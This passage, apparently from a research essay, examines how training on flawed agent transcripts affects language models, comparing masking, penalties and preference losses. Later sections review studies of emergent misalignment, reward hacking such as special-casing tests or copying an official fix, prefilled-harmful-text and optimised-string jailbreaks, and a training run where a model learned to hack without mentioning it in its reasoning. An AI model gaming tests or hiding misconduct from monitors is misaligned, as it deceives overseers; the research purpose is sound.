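The unlikelihood loss weakens as the error becomes less likely, but it pushes hardest against the tokens the model is most confident about. In a flawed step, those tokens are often correct. If the model gives the correct file name a probability of 0.95 and the wrong line number 0.30, penalizing the whole request pushes the file name down about three times as hard as the line number. The linear loss pushes only weakly on confident tokens, and it also weakens as a token's probability approaches zero.

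Wrong labels also do more harm with a penalty than with masking. In the experiment by Slinko and colleagues, 40% of the steps that the critic flagged as harmful were not actually harmful. Masking leaves these mislabelled steps out of training, but a penalty would teach the model to avoid them.

Correctly labeling an action as a mistake can still make the model avoid that action where it would be right. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) studies reinforcement learning in which an agent becomes less likely to take actions that are impossible in its current situation. Because the same weights control the agent in every situation, it also becomes less likely to take those actions where they are valid. The effect is strongest for actions that are rarely valid, such as opening doors or going down stairs, which the agent may have learned to avoid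 before it reaches any door or staircase. Similarly, a coding agent that learns not to request line 381 of a short file could become less likely to request that line in a long file.

*SWE-MeM* (2026) trains coding agents with reinforcement learning. When a successful run contains a malformed tool call or repetitive text, the method masks that step, so the step gets no credit and no penalty. One of the method's penalties applies only when the agent has almost filled its context and still does not compress its memory. A mask could not discourage that failure, because the mistake is something the agent did not do.

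### Comparing the wrong step with its correction

A penalty alone does not tell the model what to do instead. Pairwise methods supply both the wrong step and the right one and train the model to prefer the right one. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Applied to a single step, such a loss has the form

$$\ell\big(\log p(c \mid x) - \log p(e \mid x)\big)$$

where $\ell$ falls as the gap between the correction and the error widens. This brings in $\log p(c \mid x)$, which ordinary training on a correction trace leaves out. A developer can build the pair from the trace by placing the corrected request directly after $x$, without the remark about the file's length, which would make no sense there.

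Pairing also protects the good tokens at the start of a flawed step. The two requests are identical up to the last number, so the shared tokens contribute equally to both terms and cancel, leaving only the choice between 380 and 381. Tokens after the first difference do not cancel, even if they match, because the model predicts them from different contexts.

The weakness is that the loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the correction and the error, so it can improve while both fall, as long as the error's falls faster. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and defines it as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while training reduces the loss.

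The simplest experiment by Razin and colleagues resembles training on a pair that differs in one token. A model read a statement and answered in one token whether it agreed. They first trained the model on the preferred answers with SFT, then trained it with DPO on a single prompt and recorded the largest drop in the preferred answer's probability, averaged over ten runs. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that became more likely.

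Other cases were harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes".

The three-token calculation cannot produce this effect because it treats each logit as separately adjustable, and in that case the preferred token always gains. A real model computes each logit by multiplying its internal state by a fixed-length list of numbers for that token, so a change to the state moves many logits together.

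Training a model to prefer one token to another can raise the logit of a third. In a made-up example, a single number represents how much each token expresses agreement, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5. To make "No" gain on "Never", training has to move the model's state in the direction of agreement. A change of 0.5 raises the logit of "Yes" by 0.5, lowers "No" by 0.5 and lowers "Never" by 0.75. "No" gains on "Never" only because it falls less, while "Yes" rises. Similarly, training a model to prefer 380 to 381 might teach it to write smaller numbers in general.

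Razin and colleagues conclude that displacement is worst when the model represents the two responses similarly. They measure this with a score,

$$\Big\langle \sum_k h_k^+,\ \sum_k h_k^- \Big\rangle - \Big\lVert \sum_k h_k^+ \Big\rVert^2$$

where $h_k^+$ and $h_k^-$ are the internal states from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the preferred and the rejected response. A higher score means more similar responses and predicts more displacement.

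Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high scores prevented the drop and worked better than adding an ordinary SFT loss on the preferred responses.

The closer a correction is to the error it is paired with, the more precisely the pair shows what was wrong, but the more likely it is to cause displacement. Razin and colleagues tested opinions and refusals, not agents' actions, so their results do not show how large the problem is for corrected steps.

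Changing the optimiser is another possible remedy. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces displacement to the part of the loss that pushes down the rejected answer. Its analysis finds that sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours solutions where small changes to the weights have less effect on the loss, reduces displacement.

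### Learning from the model's own wrong answers

Reinforcement learning normally raises the probability of right answers and lowers that of wrong ones. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied these two effects separately in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. During training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote eight answers to each maths problem, and a program checked them. One copy of the model learned only from its right answers and another only from its wrong ones.

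The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and the percentage solved at least once in 256 attempts. MATH is a set of competition problems that are easier than those in AIME 2025. PPO uses both kinds of answer.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
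| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |

The model trained only on wrong answers was never rewarded for a right one, yet its first-attempt accuracy on MATH rose by 12.5 percentage points. Its solutions also stayed varied. Training only on right answers concentrated probability on solutions the model had already found, and with 256 attempts per problem, that model solved fewer MATH problems than the untrained model. The differences on AIME 2025 at 256 attempts are less reliable because the contest has only 30 problems.

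Zhu and colleagues explain the result with the same kind of gradient as in the three-token example, which moves probability from a wrong token to the alternatives in proportion to how probable they already are. This model solved most MATH problems before training, so its alternatives were often good. Their loss is linear in the token probabilities, so it has little effect on the confident tokens that a wrong answer shares with right ones. Training on a problem also stops once the model no longer gets it wrong.

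Results from a second model, Qwen3-4B, fit the view that the penalty brings out abilities the model already has. Zhu and colleagues trained it with long reasoning turned off. After training on wrong answers only, it solved 94.0% of MATH problems on the first attempt, close to the 94.5% it reached with long reasoning. Training on right answers only did not improve it.

*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) concludes that the benefit of training only on wrong answers is limited to certain models. On Qwen2.5-7B-Math, this training did about as well as a standard method over 32 attempts. In the paper's experiments, training on only right or only wrong answers damaged reasoning, and the damage grew as training continued.

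The kind of wrong answer also matters. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trained a separate model to write solutions that reason coherently but reach a wrong result. Learning from these solutions improved three models across seven benchmarks, while models given wrong answers chosen in simpler ways often did worse than with reinforcement learning that left those answers out. A plausible error is one the model being trained might make, so training has more probability to remove. Hamdan and Yuret's models also learned more from near misses than from obvious errors.

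**Fixed sets of wrong answers.** The methods above collect new answers throughout training, whereas RIFT has the model answer each problem eight times beforehand and trains on that fixed set. Right answers get a reward of 1 and the ordinary loss. Wrong answers get a reward of −0.2 and the linear loss, which keeps the penalty bounded. Liu and colleagues found that training on the wrong answers in this way, instead of discarding them, raised average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks from 25.6% to 37.0% for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 45.8% to 48.7% for one with 7 billion.

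The wrong answers probably did not cause these gains. The models trained only on right answers had a learning rate five times as high, which may have harmed them. A fourth model, which already reasoned at length, fell from 43.0% to 37.9% after training on its own right answers, although such data should change a model little. With RIFT instead, it reached 44.0%, only one point above where it started.

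The penalty may also have been very weak. In the paper's formula, the linear loss applies to the probability of a whole answer. A 500-token answer whose tokens average a probability of 0.9 has a probability of about $10^{-23}$, so the penalty would have almost no effect unless the software applies the loss token by token. Raising the penalty from 0.2 to 0.8 only changed the average score from 37.5% to 37.2%.

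The paper's largest reported gain, 19.1 points over eight attempts, looks like a copying error, because the comparison model's scores are identical to a different model's scores on a different measure. Liu and colleagues note a limit of their method that matters for transcripts. It treats each answer as one unit, so a single small mistake makes a mostly correct solution count as a bad example.

The unlikelihood loss has had little success on whole solutions. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, fine-tuned Qwen maths models on 50,000 correct solutions to which the models assigned low probability. Adding the unlikelihood loss on 50,000 wrong solutions to which the models assigned high probability slightly lowered average first-attempt accuracy, from 26.2% to 25.6% for the smaller model and from 38.8% to 37.0% for the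 larger one. After further reinforcement learning, the smaller model scored 0.6 points higher with the unlikelihood loss than without it, and the larger model showed no gain.

Mu and colleagues had to keep the weight $\alpha$ at 0.0001. At 0.0003, the smaller model's score on AIME 2025 fell from 26.7% to 15.0%, though at 0.0005 it was 24.8%, so chance played some part. They attribute the instability to a gradient that explodes when the model is confident, because it contains the factor $p_e/(1-p_e)$. But the other factor, $p_j$, cannot exceed $1-p_e$, so the gradient on any logit stays below 1.

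A simpler explanation is that the unlikelihood loss penalizes high-probability tokens most, and a highly probable wrong solution consists mostly of such tokens, many of them correct.

### Masking and penalising compared

Wang and colleagues, whose masked model learned facts about fictional authors without learning to write their names, also trained a model with the unlikelihood loss on the names. The two models are directly comparable because both losses covered the same tokens. The masked model used a name in 4.1% of its answers and the penalised model in 1.5%. The penalty did not reduce the model's knowledge. The penalised model answered 22.3% of questions completely correctly, compared with 20.8% for the masked model, a difference within the variation between runs.

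Conditions were close to ideal for a penalty because the developer knew exactly which tokens to penalise, the model already tended to write them, and "he" or "she" was an easy replacement.

The comparison on toxic posts was less favourable. About 5% of the training text came from Reddit discussions with toxic content. With both methods, the model recognised toxic comments better and produced less toxic text than with ordinary training on the same posts. But the penalised model improved less at predicting harmless Reddit posts. Perplexity on them was 18.8 for a model trained without the Reddit text, 17.9 for the penalised model, 17.4 for the model trained on everything and 17.1 for the masked model. There was no difference on other text.

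Toxic and harmless posts share much of their style and vocabulary, so the penalty on toxic sentences probably limited what the model learned about harmless ones. Masking also kept a better balance than the penalty between recognising toxicity and not producing it as the amount of toxic text grew.

The two methods covered different sentences. The mask covered every sentence that a classifier considered even possibly toxic. Wang and colleagues penalised only the sentences that the classifier rated almost certainly toxic, because penalising the doubtful ones had made the model slightly worse. The penalised model therefore trained normally on the doubtful sentences. This makes the comparison inexact, but the reason for the difference shows that the penalty needed more certain labels than masking did.

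On this evidence, penalising wrong tokens works better than masking them when the developer can identify them exactly and the model already has a good replacement. Agent transcripts seldom meet both conditions. The labels on them usually cover whole steps and come from fallible critics, which favours masking.

A penalty can also help where masking cannot. The repetition that Welleck and colleagues reduced was almost absent from their training text, so masking could not have removed it. The same applies to any habit that a model shows in its own runs but not in its training transcripts. And if every example of some step contains the error, masking all of them gives the student no training signal to change, while a penalty at least lowers the error's probability. Whether the student then gets the step right depends on which alternative was next most likely.

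A developer could mask the whole request for lines 345 to 381 and penalise only the final number. This would avoid penalising the good tokens, but none of these experiments tested it on agents' mistakes.

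## What if the flaw is misconduct and not a slip?

We can infer little about an agent from its request for line 381 of a 380-line file, but an agent that copies the official fix from the project's version history has done something its developer doesn't want it to do in any setting. Training on this kind of misconduct can change how a model behaves in settings unrelated to the training data. Models can learn to stop partway through harmful text and refuse, but the experiments that trained them to do this excluded the harmful text from the loss, so they don't show what happens when it is included. Even if the bad act is removed from the data, a model can still learn the tendency behind it from what remains.

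### From one bad act to many

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) recounts that other researchers have since produced it with wrong medical advice and with episodes of reward hacking, in which a model gets its reward by exploiting the test instead of doing the task.

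It is only a conjecture that a student learns its teacher's ordinary slips as part of how an author behaves, but the idea has better support for misconduct. Code with a hidden security flaw is the kind a malicious assistant would write, and a malicious assistant would also give harmful advice. The broad misalignment that comes from training on such code largely goes away when the data include an innocent reason for the flaw. In a control experiment by Betley and colleagues, the users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the trained model did not become broadly misaligned. Inoculation prompting relies on a similar effect.

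*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses such findings to predict misalignment from the training data. A language model reads a sample of the data and scores it from 0 to 100 on four properties: whether the data teach a coherent bad character, whether the bad behaviour looks competent and intentional rather than random, whether it reflects a broad attitude such as disregard for the user, and how common and strong the bad examples are. An agent's request to read past the end of a file would score low on the first three. A copied fix that the agent presents as its own work would score much higher.

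There is no sharp line between misconduct and a slip, since subtly wrong health advice can also cause emergent misalignment. Transcripts in which an agent keeps guessing what files contain and never checks might read as if they were written by someone who does not care about being right, though none of these papers tested that.

Changing the training schedule is unlikely to help. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several schedules to see whether a model could learn the narrow behaviour without the broad one. They found no strong case of a model that fitted the bad data equally well but was better aligned elsewhere. Fine-tuning also shifted the model's internal activations similarly on training and test prompts.

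### How much bad data it takes

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) mixed secure code with insecure code, and correct health advice with subtly incorrect advice, in varying proportions. Emergent misalignment appeared once the share of bad data reached a threshold somewhere between 25% and 75%. This might reassure a developer who finds misconduct in one transcript out of fifty.

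But the paper also tracked internal features linked to a misaligned persona, and in some mixtures these showed warning signs while the measured misalignment rate was still 0%. So a score of zero on a standard set of questions does not show that the bad examples had no effect.

The questions a model is asked also affect how often it gives misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations, then tested it with a system prompt that shared some elements with the code examples. Under that prompt, misaligned answers became more common as the share of insecure code rose. On some individual questions, though, the rate peaked at a middling share and then fell, and on others it jumped suddenly. A developer who trains an agent on coding transcripts will normally use it for coding, so its everyday prompts may bring out the misconduct.

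The effect also depends on which bad examples the data contain. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* used training data attribution, which estimates how much each example contributes to a behaviour. Training on one 5% of the bad examples produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while a different 5% produced 20%. A filter that catches most of the misconduct could therefore leave much of the damage if it misses the influential examples.

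Later training can repair much of the harm. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 insecure examples and fine-tuned it again to realign it. Every kind of misaligned behaviour the paper measured became rarer, although some had not returned to their original levels after 180 training steps.

### Refusing after a harmful opening

In a correction trace for misconduct, an agent might copy the official fix, admit that it should not have, and then work out the fix itself. The closest experiments involve chat models and harmful requests.

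Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96.1% of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

where $h_1$ is its first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Training can bring the product close to zero by lowering the first factor alone. The model then rarely starts a harmful answer, but it will probably finish one that somebody else has started. When Qi and colleagues inserted the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases.

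To teach the model to stop, Qi and colleagues used 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training examples, the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer came before the refusal, even if this cut the answer off mid-sentence. In the other half, the refusal directly followed the request. In both halves, they computed the loss only on the refusal. If $x$ is the request, $e$ is the harmful opening and $c$ is the refusal, the first half raises $\log p(c \mid x, e)$ and the second half raises $\log p(c \mid x)$. The second term rewards a right first attempt, and an ordinary correction trace lacks it. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on its own earlier answers to harmless instructions.

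The table shows the percentage of attacks that produced harmful answers. The attacks in the third and fourth rows use a string of characters that a search program optimises to make the model comply. In the last two rows, the attacker samples answers under many decoding settings.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens inserted | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| First 40 tokens inserted | 57.0 | 4.5 |
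| Optimised string, first benchmark | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Optimised string, second benchmark | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied decoding settings, first benchmark | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Varied decoding settings, second benchmark | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The first two rows measure recovery from text that the model did not write. In the last two, the model writes everything itself, so the improvement could come from fewer harmful openings, better recovery, or both. Qi and colleagues did not count how often the trained model began a harmful answer. Training made the model slightly less useful on ordinary instructions, where its win rate against an older model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

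### Resetting after unsafe text

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, gave models a way to withdraw what they had written. When the model produces a special reset token, the software discards everything before it and shows the user only what follows. The discarded text stays in the model's context while it writes the new answer. With $r$ for the reset token, the loss on a safety example is

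$$-\log p(r, c \mid x, e) - \log p(c \mid x)$$

The loss again excludes the unsafe opening $e$, which Zhang and colleagues left out "to prevent making the unsafe response more likely". The term $\log p(c \mid x)$ is again present.

They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with SFT and then with DPO. DPO trained the models to prefer an unsafe opening followed by a reset and a safe answer over the same opening continued into an unsafe answer. Both responses share the opening, so its probability cancels in the comparison and DPO doesn't directly reward it either. Other pairs discouraged resetting from a safe answer to an unsafe one.

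The table gives percentages of 1,033 safety prompts under greedy decoding. The comparison models trained on the same data without resets.

| Model and training | Unsafe, no resets taught | Unsafe, resets taught | Answers with a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, SFT | 10.6 | 9.0 | 2.4 |
| Gemma, SFT and DPO | 10.8 | 6.1 | 60.6 |
| Llama, SFT | 5.3 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| Llama, SFT and DPO | 5.2 | 1.5 | 49.9 |

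After SFT alone, Gemma reset in 56.7% of cases and Llama in 66.7% when someone else had written the beginning of a compliant answer for them. They seldom reset after their own unsafe text. Even if every reset in the table stopped an unsafe answer, Gemma stopped only about a fifth of its unsafe answers and Llama about one in 25. Wu and colleagues found a similar gap between inserted errors and a model's own errors in multiplication and Sudoku.

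Some resets after DPO followed safe text, so the high reset rates don't necessarily mean that the models had begun to write unsafe text more often. In one case, Llama declined to write a tutorial on fake news, reset, and declined again. This may have happened because no training pair discouraged a reset from one safe answer to another. Zhang and colleagues did not report how many resets followed an unsafe opening.

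Another of their tests gives some indirect evidence that training did not make Llama much more inclined to write unsafe answers. They lowered the reset token's logit by 20 while Llama was writing, which should prevent most resets. Roughly 3% of its answers were then unsafe, about twice the rate without this change but still below the comparison model's 5.2%. The test is not conclusive, since Llama could still have begun an unsafe answer and turned back without a reset, or reset despite the lower logit.

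Resets helped more when the models sampled their answers than when they used greedy decoding. Sampling at a temperature of 1 raised the share of unsafe answers from 5.2% to 14.4% for the comparison Llama, but only from 1.5% to 2.8% for the one with resets. Sampling produces unsafe openings that greedy decoding avoids, and a model with resets can discard them.

Later methods withdraw less text. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) teaches the model to go back and replace only the bad passage, because discarding pages of good writing over one toxic sentence is wasteful. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model outputs the type of violation and then how far to step back.

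*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that models often have the information they need to stop. The researchers inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn at points in the middle of an answer and read the model's activations there. These activations distinguished harmful answers more clearly the further the answer had progressed, while activations at the last ordinary token showed no such separation. Tsui similarly found that adding "Wait" prompts a model to correct errors it would otherwise leave alone.

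A reset can remove a harmful sentence before the user sees it, but it cannot restore a file that an agent has deleted or recall an email the agent has sent.

### If the misconduct stayed in the loss

According to *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, methods that teach resets typically mask the harmful text. None of these experiments includes a version with the harmful text left in the loss. Ye and colleagues made that comparison for wrong steps in school maths and found that masking hardly mattered for their models. There are reasons to expect that it would matter more for misconduct.

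If Qi and colleagues had not masked the harmful openings, half of their safety examples would have trained the model to begin with harmful text. By the counting argument for slips, the rate of harmful openings on such requests would then have risen from nearly zero towards 50%, though the model might still have refused a few words later each time.

In another experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful answers, without any refusals. After only six updates, the share of harmful requests it complied with had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. The first few tokens had by far the highest loss, and the model's predictions changed most there, as one would expect if surprising tokens affect training most. An unmasked correction trace would contain the same surprising tokens, though the refusals in the data would train the model in the opposite direction.

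The admission might also change what the model learns about the author. Training on an assistant that cheats and then owns up might cause less general misalignment than training on one that hides it. It might equally teach the model that cheating is acceptable as long as it apologises. An experiment would have to compare transcripts with and without the admission, leaving the misconduct unmasked in both.

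Qi and colleagues also tested a way to protect a model when nobody has labelled the bad text. It multiplies the usual training push on each token by a weight

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{p_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

where $p_0$ is the original model's probability for the token, $p_\theta$ is the current one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more probable than it was originally. A larger $\beta_t$ makes it shrink sooner, and Qi and colleagues used large values for the first five tokens only.

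With this limit, the model complied with 4.6% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on the 100 harmful answers, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. It still learned to summarise conversations almost as well, but scored 37.4% on school maths instead of 41.7%. The method relies on refusals happening in the first few words. An agent's misconduct can begin at any turn, so protecting the opening of its first message would not stop it from learning to copy the official fix at step 20.

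### Honest answers with reasoning about cheating

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) shows that a model can learn to cheat from examples that contain no cheating. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with visible tests, one of which was wrong. A program could pass that test only by treating the test's input as a special case. They used a system prompt to tell the model to pass the tests even if it had to do this, and it did so in 28% of its answers.

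The researchers sampled ten answers per problem, kept only honest ones and inspected them by hand. They then fine-tuned the same model on these 146 answers with the system prompt removed. The model cheated more often than before on new problems of the same kind, but it cheated less often when they kept the system prompt in the training data.

The difference probably comes from the reasoning before the answers. In one example, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers, and the faulty test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a special case to get round the test, then wrote the correct function. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them and 20% noted that one was wrong. (A language model did the counting.)

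One commenter on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* suggested that reasoning about tests was less familiar to the model than honest answers were. This fits the rule that surprising examples change a model more. GPT-4o-mini usually answered honestly already, so the honest answers taught it little. The same rule could explain the results when the researchers trained other models on the 146 answers. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had cheated often before, cheated less, though still more than they did after training with the system prompt kept in.

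The experiment is the reverse of *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, where the training prompt was the more permissive of the two prompts and gaming became rarer.

The post also reports that training on honest answers caused nearly as much cheating as training on dishonest ones. This comparison is less striking than it sounds because, as another reader pointed out, the training data with dishonest answers still contained the prompt that asked for cheating, which would have worked as an inoculation. The researchers saw the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it.

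They did not test whether masking the reasoning would have prevented the effect. But the result suggests that masking only the bad act is not enough. Suppose an agent writes that the official fix must be somewhere in the version history, then searches for it and copies it. If the developer masks the search and the copying but not the written reasoning, the model still trains on the reasoning that led to them.

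### Traits that pass through filtered data

A trait can also pass from teacher to student through text with no visible trace of it, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A student model, fine-tuned only on those numbers, sometimes named cats as its favourite animal. They found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

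Researchers disagree about when subliminal learning happens. The original theory assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights, in which case training on the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the output is about. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) agrees that shared starting weights are necessary. It also reports that the effect disappears when the numbers are shuffled or, in versions of the experiment that use text, when the text is paraphrased. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026) reports instead that teacher and student need not share starting weights, pretraining data, data order, model size or architecture. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, the fine-tuning method.

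This dispute affects how to interpret the reward-hacking experiment. The researchers argued that subliminal learning could not be the whole explanation, because training on the honest answers also raised cheating in models other than the one that wrote them, compared with training that kept the system prompt in. That argument is weaker if traits can pass between different models, but the visible reasoning about tests is still the simpler explanation.

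*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) separated the effects of the teacher and the data, and found that the teacher determines the direction of the transfer and the data determine its size. The paper also notes that SFT shows the student only the tokens the teacher sampled. Methods that train the student on the teacher's full probabilities give it more information.

A developer who masks every visible act of misconduct in a misaligned teacher's transcripts still trains on the rest of that teacher's text, which may carry hidden signs of the misalignment. Having another model paraphrase the transcripts might disrupt those signs, which would be an advantage over masking, if the results from short texts carry over to long transcripts. This concern applies only to teachers with a lasting trait. A well-behaved teacher that occasionally misreads a file's length has no such trait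 to pass on.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Google accidentally tested what happens when training discourages a model from mentioning its misconduct. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

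If the 26% fairly measures the increase in hacks, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The drop in hacking terms therefore greatly overstates the improvement. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks at about the same rate throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to leave more hacks unmentioned.

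This result comes from reinforcement learning, so it does not carry over directly to edited transcripts. The model was writing its own text and could avoid the penalty by hacking without saying so. Masking a passage gives a model no such incentive, because its predictions there don't count toward the loss.

Some edits could still have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues rewrote passages in which an agent cited a guide it could not see but left its decisions unchanged, which was harmless because the decisions were good. If an agent had instead looked for the official fix and copied it, the same edit would delete the sentence about looking for it and keep the copying as a training target. This would directly train the model to cheat without mentioning it.

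Misconduct is also harder to find when an agent doesn't mention it in its written reasoning. A judge that looks for cheating there would miss more than a third of the hacks in transcripts from a model like the one at the end of Google's run, and those hacks would stay in the loss.
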